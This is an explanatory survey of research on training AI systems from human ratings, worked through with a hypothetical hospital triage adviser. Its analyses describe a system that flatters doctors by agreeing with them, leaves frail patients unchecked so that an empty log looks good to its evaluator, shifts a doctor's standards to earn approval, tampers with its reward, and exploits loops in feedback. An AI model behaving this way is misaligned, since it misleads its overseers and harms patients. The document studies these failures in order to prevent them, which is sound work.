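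Shapira and colleagues prove when a reward model trained on judges' comparisons will, on average, favour agreement over correction. It does so exactly when the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing response, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, are positive. The proof assumes unlimited data and choices that fit the model's formula, such as Bradley-Terry. Counting the pairs in which most judges prefer agreement can mislead. If judges prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are negative and the reward favours correction. A few cases in which doctors almost unanimously reject a dangerous agreement can therefore outweigh a slight preference for agreement elsewhere.

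Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges may like agreement. It may feel supportive even to a judge who does not share the user's belief, or the judge may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. This would be the case for the triage adviser if the doctor who wrote "probably indigestion" also rated the reply. A hospital could have another doctor do the rating.

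One test of how common the reward gap is used factual questions on which the user had suggested or pressed for a wrong answer. For each question, it compared 64 responses generated with instructions to agree with the user and 64 generated with instructions to correct the user, using scores from public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring response from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, which were the majority, so optimisation is not harmful in itself. The percentages are a rough guide because responses written on instruction may differ from what a system would produce unprompted.

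Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the system agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops amplification is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the indigestion example this comes to half a point, equal to the reward gap, and agreement stays at 30% because the penalty cancels only the increase that training would have caused. Someone also has to know which of the doctor's beliefs are false, at least in the training cases, and to detect agreement that may consist only of a slanted choice of facts. Shapira and colleagues warn that a system optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors, and they leave tests of the minimal penalty to future work.

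*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more pessimistically that no amount of preference data can separate "better" from "more agreeable", because a judge who picks the better of two responses reduces a rich set of preferences to one choice, in which agreement looks much like quality. This claim is too strong. More data from biased judges won't remove their bias, but Shapira and colleagues' result, which already assumes unlimited data, shows that comparisons can favour correction when judges recognise the mistake and punish it heavily. Researchers also disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy in practice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that the preference stages of training raised sycophancy modestly or not at all, and that on one measure it was already high before those stages.

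### Yes men

An adviser can learn to agree with a doctor even when the doctor has no desire for agreement. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this happens in firms where managers judge workers subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* gives the basic model. A boss needs an estimate of some number $X$. A worker can put in effort to obtain a good estimate $S$, and the boss has a rougher estimate $B$. If nobody will ever learn more about $X$, the boss can judge whether the worker made an effort only by how close the worker's report comes to $B$.

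This scheme is harmless only as long as the worker knows nothing about the boss's opinion. In that case, the worker's best guess of $B$ is also the best guess of $X$, so an honest report earns the most.

For the adviser, put urgency on a scale from 0 to 100 and assume no prior information about the patient. The adviser's reading of the record gives 70, with a typical error of 6. The doctor will form an opinion with a typical error of 8, and will then reward the adviser for coming close to it. The wording of the doctor's note suggests an opinion of about 40, give or take 5. Going by the record alone, the adviser would predict that the doctor's opinion is 70, give or take 10 (the square root of $6^2 + 8^2$). The note is twice as precise, so it gets four times the weight, and the report that earns the most is

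$$\frac{1 \times 70 + 4 \times 40}{5} = 46$$

An adviser that reported only its own finding would give 70. An adviser that also used the note as evidence, and reported its best estimate of the patient's urgency, would give 61. The doctor, whose own estimate is 40, receives a report of 46 and takes it as independent confirmation, although it mostly reflects the note.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to avoid incentive contracts, accepting less effort to keep its workers honest. This implies that stronger incentives for agreement lead to more slanting, provided that something else pulls the worker towards honesty. If a human adviser minds deviating from 70 as much as missing the doctor's opinion, the best compromise is 58, and tripling the reward for agreement moves it to 52. A system trained on agreement alone has no incentive to stay near 70, so its best report is 46 however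 small the reward is. Training methods that penalise departures from the system's starting behaviour can provide that incentive, if the system started out honest.

Prendergast (1999), a review of research on incentives, argues that incentives should also be weak in jobs where workers can shift their effort towards whatever the firm pays for. Firms should avoid performance pay in such jobs, and complex jobs will seldom have explicit contracts. A hospital could follow this advice by not training the adviser on ratings for the most complicated patients, but it would lose whatever the adviser might have learned from those ratings.

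Other economists dispute that honesty requires weak incentives. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, prove that better contracts, which they call integrity contracts, can secure both effort and truthful reports. The triage example suggests how. The hospital could have the adviser report both its own finding (70) and its reading of the doctor's opinion (40), then calculate the weighted average itself and compare the result with the doctor's opinion. The adviser would then lose nothing by reporting both numbers truthfully, but it would gain nothing either, since other pairs have the same weighted average of 46. The hospital would also need to know how accurate each source is.

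In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study workers who compete for promotion and find that yes men appear when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives. The firm in their model can respond by strengthening incentives, for instance with a larger pay rise on promotion, so whether strong incentives lead to conformity depends on the kind of contract. Their condition about information suggests a more practical remedy for a hospital, which is to have doctors rate the adviser after learning how the patient fared. A doctor can then compare the advice with the outcome, not only with his own first impression.

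### A doctor who sees only the log

A doctor can want nothing but good care and still reward harm, if the harm is out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest with beliefs. Training then maximises how good the system's behaviour looks to the judge. Call this apparent performance $J_{\text{obs}}$, and call true performance $J$. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the apparently best policy can fail, each by comparison with the truly best one:

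- *Deceptive inflation*: the judge overestimates the system's results by more on average, and its apparent performance goes up.
- *Overjustification*: the judge underestimates the system's results by less on average, but its true performance goes down. The system is spending something of value to make a good impression.

They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the former must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and the reasoning is short. Let $E^+$ be the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate. For any policy,

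$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that appears best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one. Its $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore be larger, so its $E^+$ is higher, its $E^-$ is lower, or both.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with two examples, in which a software assistant can hide error messages or fill the log with needless detail. The same thing can happen in a waiting room. Suppose the adviser decides which patients a nurse checks again, and a doctor later rates the adviser from a log of only those checks. An uneventful wait is worth 10, a deterioration that a check catches is worth 0, and one that nobody catches is worth −50. Each check subtracts 3 for the nurse's time. Some patients are frail and have a 10% chance of deteriorating, while the rest are robust and never do. The log doesn't show which patients are frail.

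For frail patients, checking is right because it is worth $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 6$ on average, while not checking is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$. For robust patients, not checking is right because it is worth 10, while checking is worth 7.

An unchecked patient leaves nothing in the log. A doctor who believes that such a patient was fine with probability $q$ values the empty log at $10q - 50(1-q)$, or $60q - 50$. For a trusting doctor with $q = 0.96$, this is 7.6, more than the 6 for checking frail patients. The adviser therefore learns to leave frail patients unchecked, and their true outcome falls from 6 to 4. The result is deceptive inflation, with the average overestimate rising from 0 to 5.76, all of it from patients who deteriorated unseen.

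A suspicious doctor with $q = 0.90$ values the empty log at only 4. The adviser now correctly checks the frail patients, but it also checks the robust ones, because the doctor would then see an outcome of 7, which is better than 4. This lowers the robust patients' true outcome from 10 to 7, which is overjustification. The results are worst with a doctor in between. At $q = 0.94$ the doctor values the empty log at 6.4, so the adviser wrongly checks the robust patients and neglects the frail ones. No value of $q$ produces the right choice for both groups, because the adviser checks the frail patients only when $q$ is below 0.933 and leaves the robust ones unchecked only when $q$ is above 0.95.

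"Deceptive" here describes an effect and does not require intention. The adviser in the example needs no concept of the doctor's beliefs, because training reinforces whatever earned the better rating. Lang and colleagues make some generous assumptions, including unlimited comparisons and a judge who reliably tends to choose the option with the higher expected value. They expect results in practice to be at least as bad as in their model, and there is some support for this from experiments in which training produced systems that misled their evaluators.

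One remedy is to model what the judge believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of the software task. Ordinary training failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In their theory, the correction can fail because the ratings contain only an average over what the judge cannot see. In the waiting room, for example, the doctor who values an empty log at 7.6 would give exactly the same ratings if a missed deterioration did no harm and every unchecked patient were worth 7.6. When the ratings contain enough information, Lang and colleagues prove that a small mistake about the judge's beliefs causes only a small mistake about values.

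Showing the doctor more may be simpler. The hospital could follow up a random sample of unchecked patients, which the adviser can't predict, and tell the doctor the true outcome for each. With the trusting doctor, the hospital would have to follow up more than 44% of unchecked patients before the adviser stopped gaining approval by neglecting the frail. The figure would be lower if the doctor also learned from the sample to trust an empty log less.

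### A doctor whose standards can change

All of these models assume that the doctor's standards stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the judge's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how the judge values everything the system does. The system's actions can change that state.

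The main example is Bob, whose system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. The first exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's ratings does better by converting him than by leaving him alone.

Something similar could happen with a doctor and a new practice, such as a different way of ranking confused elderly patients. At first the doctor rates the new practice at −4 a week and the usual one at 0. After a week of seeing the new practice recommended, he has got used to it and rates it at +1 a week from then on. Over ten weeks, the ratings he gives at the time add up to $-4 + 9 = 5$, which beats the usual practice's total of 0. The new practice would total −40 if he kept to his original standards throughout, and 10 if he used his final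 ones.

"Satisfy the supervisor" therefore has no single meaning here. The original doctor and the later one disagree about which policy is best, and knowing everything about both does not settle whose view should count. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. The sums also don't show whether the influence was good. They are the same whether the new practice catches delirium early and the doctor has learned something, or it leaves confused patients waiting for hours and he has stopped noticing.

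Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system, and find a fault in each.

| What the system maximises | Choice in the example | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's ratings at the time | New practice | Pays for any influence that later ratings make up for |
| The final doctor's verdict on the whole period | New practice | Ignores every earlier objection |
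| The original doctor's verdict on the whole period | Usual practice | Can lock in the doctor's starting mistakes |
| The verdict of the doctor as he would have become without the system | Usual practice | Gives up on helping him improve further |
| Ratings at the time, with all influence forbidden | Usual practice | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The next rating only | Usual practice | Still rewards influence that pays at once |
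| The verdict of one chosen version of the doctor | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose the right version |
| A result that every version of the doctor finds at least as good as inaction | Usual practice | Often permits only inaction |

Ordinary preference training resembles the second row, since people usually compare responses after reading them. A response can flatter or impress the judge before they decide, and the objective ignores what they would have thought beforehand. A system with the third row's objective can still change people, even though it gets no reward for their later changes of mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original wish turns him into a poet and keeps him one after he comes to dislike it.

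Limiting how far ahead the system plans is a form of weaker optimisation, and it helps prevent some kinds of influence. In the hospital example, the new practice is worthwhile for the system only if it looks at least six weeks ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change in the judge, that influence always becomes the best policy over a long enough period if it permanently raises the average rating. But only a system that looks ahead will avoid clickbait, which gains a click now and loses the user's trust later. An adviser that soothed the doctor with false certainty would likewise gain approval now and lose trust later.

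Penalising influence has similar problems. A one-off penalty of 20 for changing the doctor's standards would protect him for 25 weeks, after which the extra approval would exceed the penalty. A complete ban would protect him indefinitely, but it would also rule out teaching him anything. Both require estimating how his views would have developed without the adviser, which is hard in a hospital where doctors constantly learn from patients and each other. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, in the last row of the table, permits influence that every version of the doctor would welcome. No influence in the example meets that condition, because the original doctor objects.

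### Corrupted ratings

The rating can also go wrong while the doctor's standards stay fixed. For example, the rating form might default to "approve" whenever the adviser's explanation runs past one screen, and busy doctors might leave it that way. Everitt and colleagues model this by giving each situation a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. Their examples include software bugs, faulty sensors, a deceived supervisor, and a system that takes control of its own reward signal. Taking control of the signal is the extreme case of reward tampering, in which a system changes the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task better.

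The first result is that, without some assumption about how the ratings can go wrong, no learning method is much use. The proof pairs every possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a situation whose true reward is 0.9 in one world has a true reward of 0.1 in the other, but the ratings are corrupted differently, so the observed ratings are identical. The adviser can't tell the two worlds apart, however many ratings of this kind it collects, so it behaves the same in both. If its decisions on 100 patients are truly worth 80 in one world, they are worth 20 in the other. In the worst case, every policy therefore falls short of the ideal by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

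Abel and colleagues recommend that a system treat the rating as evidence of the true reward. Everitt and colleagues show that such a system can still do almost as badly as possible, even when at most two situations have corrupted ratings and most situations are truly rewarding. With ten situations that might be corrupted, the worst-case loss approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1 per decision. After trying everything, the system settles on the situation whose rating looks most like a sign of real value, and that rating may be corrupted. This happens because the system learns the reward of each situation only while in that situation, so no other evidence contradicts a corrupted rating.

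The remedy is to let the system learn about a situation from feedback given outside it. For the adviser, this could mean having doctors in other departments rate its long explanations on forms with no default answer. If at most two departments have corrupted ratings, five departments are enough, because at least three must be correct and they form a majority. A single department whose ratings the hospital knows to be sound would also be enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that with feedback like this a system can learn the true reward and that its average loss falls towards zero.

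The majority vote works for local faults, such as a badly designed form. It fails if doctors in most departments share a prejudice, and Everitt and colleagues accept that systematic human error needs different assumptions. Outside ratings also don't resolve the ambiguity that Carroll and colleagues describe. They can show that a doctor who works with the adviser now judges confused elderly patients differently from his colleagues elsewhere, but if good results persuaded him, his colleagues may be wrong.

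## Studies of how consistently people judge and give feedback

A doctor's ratings could serve as a reward if the same advice for the same patient always received the same rating and a higher total meant the adviser had done better. Experiments on how people teach and judge cast doubt on both conditions.

### Praise as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people online to train virtual dogs. Each dog had to cross a grid of nine tiles from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, keeping to a path and out of the garden. After every step, the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

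A dog that takes praise to mean "that was the right step" will learn the route to the house, but a dog that wants as much praise as possible may never go in, because the praise stops there. It can earn more by walking most of the path, cutting back through the garden to the start and repeating the loop. If the teacher praises every right step and punishes every wrong one equally, each six-step loop earns four praises (three for steps along the path and one for stepping out of the garden) and two punishments, a net gain of two.

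In the first experiment, participants rated 24 steps, each taken by a different dog. They also said whether a dog would accept trades such as two scoldings for three praises. Based on these answers, the ratings of 36 of the 39 participants created at least one loop of steps that a dog would find worthwhile. The six-step loop earned 1.20 on average. Some participants praised any step onto the path, even a backward one, so a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth.

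A teacher can stop a loop from earning the dog a net reward by no longer praising steps it has mastered. Participants who trained a single dog that improved over time did praise it less. After seven days of perfect behavior, the net reward for the six-step loop averaged only 0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but participants were still praising the steps along the way.

Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train programs that learned from the feedback as it arrived. Programs that treated feedback as a comment on each step learned the whole task. Programs that maximised feedback learned to stay on the path, but participants generally could not get them to finish. Participants did not reduce the praise that these programs were exploiting. A simulated teacher that rewarded them only for reaching the house could train every program, so the failures came from how people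 give feedback, not the difficulty of the task.

The triage adviser could find a similar loop. Suppose a doctor gives it +1 for changing a patient's level for the better and −0.5 for changing it for the worse. Moving a patient from level 2 to level 3 and back then earns 0.5 per round trip, while getting the level right and leaving it alone earns nothing. Preventing this requires the feedback around every possible loop to add up to zero or less, which a busy doctor is unlikely to check.

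These participants were online workers training cartoon dogs, so the results don't show how often doctors would create such loops. But the habit of using feedback to communicate does seem to be general. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message.

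### Feedback that depends on the learner's habits

People also rate the same action differently depending on what they expect from the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at a task, and showed it behaving that way twice. On the third run, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the first step of that route 9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

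MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following the current policy $\pi$ from situation $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and then following that policy. The advantage is therefore the improvement over what the learner would normally do. Suppose that for a patient with chest pain, level 4 is worth 0, level 3 is worth 6 and level 2 is worth 10. A doctor who graded by advantage would give these ratings:

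| Adviser's usual advice | Rating for level 4 | Rating for level 3 | Rating for level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Level 3 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Level 2 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

This is sensible teaching, but it misleads a system that treats the ratings as fixed rewards. Suppose the doctor gave most ratings of level 3 early in training (+6) and most ratings of level 2 after the adviser had mastered it (0). A reward model fitted to these ratings would score level 3 higher, and the adviser would unlearn level 2, the right answer, because the doctor had stopped praising it.

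COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, avoids this by using each rating to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable numbers, $f$ is the feedback and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Zero feedback leaves it unchanged, so the doctor's silence about level 2 has no effect on it. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of the action, stops common actions from gaining extra weight just because the system tries them more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve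 by the trainer's values.

In a test on a small wheeled robot with a camera, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An older method, TAMER, learns a fixed reward from the feedback. When the robot used TAMER, many rapid rewards taught it to stay near the ball, but a single smaller reward for staying then made it drive away, because that reward lowered TAMER's estimate of what staying was worth. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, since the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to use.

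A simpler way to deal with shifting standards is to ask doctors to compare two recommendations. In the table, level 2 scores 4 points higher than level 3 in every row, because subtracting one rating from the other cancels out the adviser's usual performance. For single decisions like these, comparisons should therefore give a hospital a steadier signal than separate ratings.

### The same choice on different days

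People are also inconsistent when they compare options. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The first study described patients by years of life gained, dependent children, drinking and criminal record. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, future working hours and obesity. Each session had 60 choices, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

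When nearly everyone agreed on the answer, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, the researchers report that people departed from their usual answer in around 10–18% of responses, though the averages for the four pairs that really divided people range from 10% to 14%. These figures understate how often a person's answers differ between two sessions, because either answer could be the unusual one. For the least stable pair, the reported mean and spread imply that two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

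Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. Boerstler and colleagues discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, and on the controversial pairs people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones. Answers were less stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. This complicates training because close cases are the ones that show where a person draws the line.

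The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap looks smaller because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error. Even for an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, so part of the apparent inconsistency comes from the fitting.

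Most of the participants were in the United States and none had anything at stake, so surgeons or kidney patients might judge more or less consistently. Some doctors do change their judgment when they see a hard case twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time.

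### How far physicians agree with each other

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. To check its grading, physicians judged whether answers met criteria such as advising someone to go to hospital in an emergency. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians graded it. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

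This is worse than it sounds, because the physicians passed 77% of the answers. Two graders who each passed 77% at random would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians disagreed only a little over a third less often than chance would predict. They disagreed on 25.8% of cases for the criteria about emergency referrals, which are the closest to triage.

Few of the splits arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences in strictness account for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the choice of criterion accounts for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers on which the physicians agreed, so Borgohain and Mariathas go too far in treating all of it as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. Disagreement about the same case makes up roughly 60% of all the variation, as estimated from the rate of splits.

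Missing information was the clearest cause identified for disagreement among physicians. They split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A hospital could therefore reduce some disagreement by giving its raters a fuller record, though missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in where physicians disagree. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, also found substantial but uneven agreement when two groups of physicians graded the same 82,500 points.

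*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (Brownstein and Balicer, 2026) comes closer than studies of grading to the ethical question of whose interests come first. It uses 50 clinical dilemmas, each offering a choice between medically reasonable recommendations. Some of the dilemmas sharply divided a panel of physicians based in the United States. Language models often acknowledged the values on both sides but gave nearly the same answer every time, even where the physicians were split. A model's consistency therefore does not show that doctors agree with it, and one widely used model would apply its own priorities to a great many patients.

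Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, says that health professionals often disagree about triage because they weigh urgency, overall benefit and expense differently. Military medics differ in their priorities too. Kohane judged three language models against his own choices between pairs of patients. When he changed that standard to put every patient with eye pain first, the models' ranking shifted substantially. A hospital that lets one doctor define the right answer may be measuring how closely a system matches that doctor's peculiarities.

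### What panels and repeated questions can fix

A rating can be wrong because the doctor wavers from day to day, because this doctor leans one way, or because all the doctors lean the same way. If $n$ doctors each rate a case $m$ times, and these errors are independent of each other, the average squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{nm}$$

where $b$ is the shared bias, $\sigma_p$ is the typical size of a doctor's personal lean and $\sigma_d$ is the typical day-to-day variation. Suppose doctors rate urgency from 0 to 100 and all tend to put patients who don't complain 8 points too low. With a typical personal lean of 6 and day-to-day variation of 12, the typical errors (the square roots of the formula's results) are as follows.

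| Ratings collected | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One doctor, once | 15.6 |
| One doctor, nine times | 10.8 |
| Nine doctors, once each | 9.2 |
| Unlimited doctors | 8.0 |

A panel does better than one doctor who gives the same number of ratings, because it also averages out personal leanings. Neither method removes a bias that the doctors share, and majority voting can amplify it. If each doctor independently chooses correctly 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. On cases where a common prejudice reduces each doctor's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. To find a shared bias, the hospital needs evidence from outside the panel, such as patient outcomes.

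Repeated questions are more useful for showing whether disagreement in a hospital comes from people with opposing views or from individuals who change their answers. For one pair of patients in the second kidney study, participants chose one patient over the other 52.9% of the time, but they gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If they had tossed coins, the second figure would have been about 60%. Most of the split therefore came from people with fairly steady, opposing views, and asking more people would measure it more precisely without settling it.

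A reward model trained on comparisons learns the same scores whether people disagree with each other or one person is inconsistent. If 70% of doctors always put the younger patient first and 30% always put the one who has waited longer first, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the younger patient a lead of 0.85 points. One doctor who chose the younger patient 70% of the time would produce the same lead. The model therefore represents a firm moral disagreement as a mild preference, and a system that maximises the score follows the majority every time.

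The hospital could instead record the full spread of answers and send divided cases to a person. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the spread when testing medical systems, so that a test can distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians would give. Recognising a divided case in advance is harder. When Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which of two cases had split the physicians, using features such as length and wording, their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An adviser that had to flag divided cases by itself would miss many of them.

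### Preferences that go in a circle

Sometimes no score can represent what a group of doctors prefers, even if each doctor is consistent and the hospital records every answer. Suppose three patients need one bed. Ana is the sickest, Ben would benefit most, and Carl has waited longest. Three doctors rank them as follows.

| Doctor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Ana | Ben | Carl |
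| Doctor 2 | Ben | Carl | Ana |
| Doctor 3 | Carl | Ana | Ben |

Doctors 1 and 3 prefer Ana to Ben, doctors 1 and 2 prefer Ben to Carl, and doctors 2 and 3 prefer Carl to Ana. Each of these majorities is two to one. A reward that matched them would have to satisfy

$$r(\text{Ana}) > r(\text{Ben}) > r(\text{Carl}) > r(\text{Ana})$$

which is impossible, because Ana's score would have to exceed itself.

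Training would still produce scores. If the hospital asked about each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model would give all three patients the same score, as if the doctors were indifferent, although each of them has a clear ranking. If it asked about Ana and Ben more often than about the other pairs, Ana would come first, Carl second and Ben last, although most of the doctors prefer Ben to Carl. The order would depend on which pairs the hospital asked about most, and collecting more answers in the same proportions would not change it.

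A single doctor can produce a cycle too. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that many preference models represent each person's judgment as a weighted sum of a patient's features, whereas many people in interviews described rules with thresholds. Suppose a doctor treats the more urgent patient first if the gap in urgency is more than 8 points, and otherwise the one who has waited longer. Three patients have urgency scores of 60, 55 and 50 and have waited 10, 30 and 50 minutes. The doctor puts the second ahead of the first and the third ahead of the second, because both gaps are only 5 points, but puts the first ahead of the third, because that gap is 10. No set of scores fits these choices, even though the rule is reasonable and the doctor applies it perfectly. Boerstler and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model assumes such cycles don't occur, and they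 leave the effect on their own results to later work.

These examples show that majority cycles are possible, but not that they are common. Cycles can't occur when the options lie on one scale and every doctor has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Doctors' preferences over the five triage levels plausibly meet this condition. If three doctors favour levels 2, 3 and 4 for a patient, level 3 wins a majority against every other level. There is no such scale for choosing which patient gets the last bed, because sickness, benefit and waiting time can each put a different patient first.

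## Studies of which ethical decisions people approve

Doctors who disagree about which patient should get the last bed may each prefer an adviser who would choose as they do. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested this idea on medics in a programme called In the Moment. When it announced the programme, DARPA (2022) said that combat, triage and disaster relief often have "no single right answer", and that two experienced leaders facing the same situation may decide differently. The programme therefore tries to make software decide as a particular trusted person would, rather than find the best decision, and then checks whether people trust the software more when it shares their priorities. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek (2024), explains that trust here means willingness to hand over a difficult decision.

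### Measuring a medic's priorities and matching them

The main results appear in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. Each medic first made a series of test decisions, which the researchers used to work out how strongly the medic held four priorities.

| Priority | What it measures |
|---|---|
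| Merit focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their closeness to the medic's own military unit |
| Personal safety | How far the medic puts his own safety first when in danger |
| Search or stay | How far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found |

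These scores also predicted what medics did in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. The slides don't report effect sizes, but the results suggest that the scores reflect more than how medics answer test questions.

The next step was to make an AI decide according to a given set of priorities. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) described an early version of the method in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six priorities, including fairness and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients with more moral merit. They left the language model itself unchanged. Instead, their software gives the model a written description of a priority and of how someone who holds it strongly, or weakly, would behave. The software prompts the model for a decision five times with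 the "strong" description and five times with the "weak" one, then subtracts the number of "weak" runs that chose each patient from the number of "strong" runs that did. If the model treats patient A first in four of the five "strong" runs and one of the five "weak" runs, A scores 3 and the other patient scores −3, so an AI set to hold the priority strongly treats A.

The best of the four small models Hu and colleagues tried, a version of Llama 2, picked the intended option about half the time without instructions. With the full method, it did so 83% of the time when the target was a strong priority and 86% when the target was a weak one. The method barely affected the smallest Falcon model. These figures measure how well a model follows its target, whatever the target is. For example, Hu and colleagues define fairness as not valuing anyone more for their group, identity or past actions,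 so when the target is weak fairness, the model scores a point by favouring someone on those grounds.

Giving the AI a setting also avoids a limit of the medical adviser MedEthEx. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. When two medics disagree, In the Moment can give each an AI that agrees with him.

### What the medics trusted

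McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. For each participant, the researchers chose the AI setting closest to that person's own decisions and the one furthest away. Participants saw decisions made under both settings and by a baseline AI with no setting, and rated their trust in each decision-maker.

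Participants trusted an AI more the closer its decisions were to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched a single priority and 0.23 when it matched several at once, so similarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between delegating to the matched AI and the baseline, they picked the matched AI 85% of the time.

A 5% share and an 85% preference can both be true. Suppose one medic gives every system a trust rating of about 2, another gives about 5, and both rate the matched AI slightly higher than the baseline. Most of the variation in the ratings then comes from how trusting each medic is in general, but both pick the matched AI every time they are forced to choose. The 85% figure is also limited because it compares the matched AI only with the baseline, not with the opposite setting, and because medics could not answer "neither".

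The researchers set the AI's priorities with written instructions and did not use the medics' ratings to train it. A reward built from those ratings would favour matched decisions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 85% preference gives them a lead of 1.73 points. If an adviser made matched decisions half the time before training, and training reweighted its decisions as in Shapira and colleagues' model, it would make them 97% of the time at a strength of $\beta = 2$. A small influence on trust is enough to cause this shift, because training responds to any consistent difference in reward.

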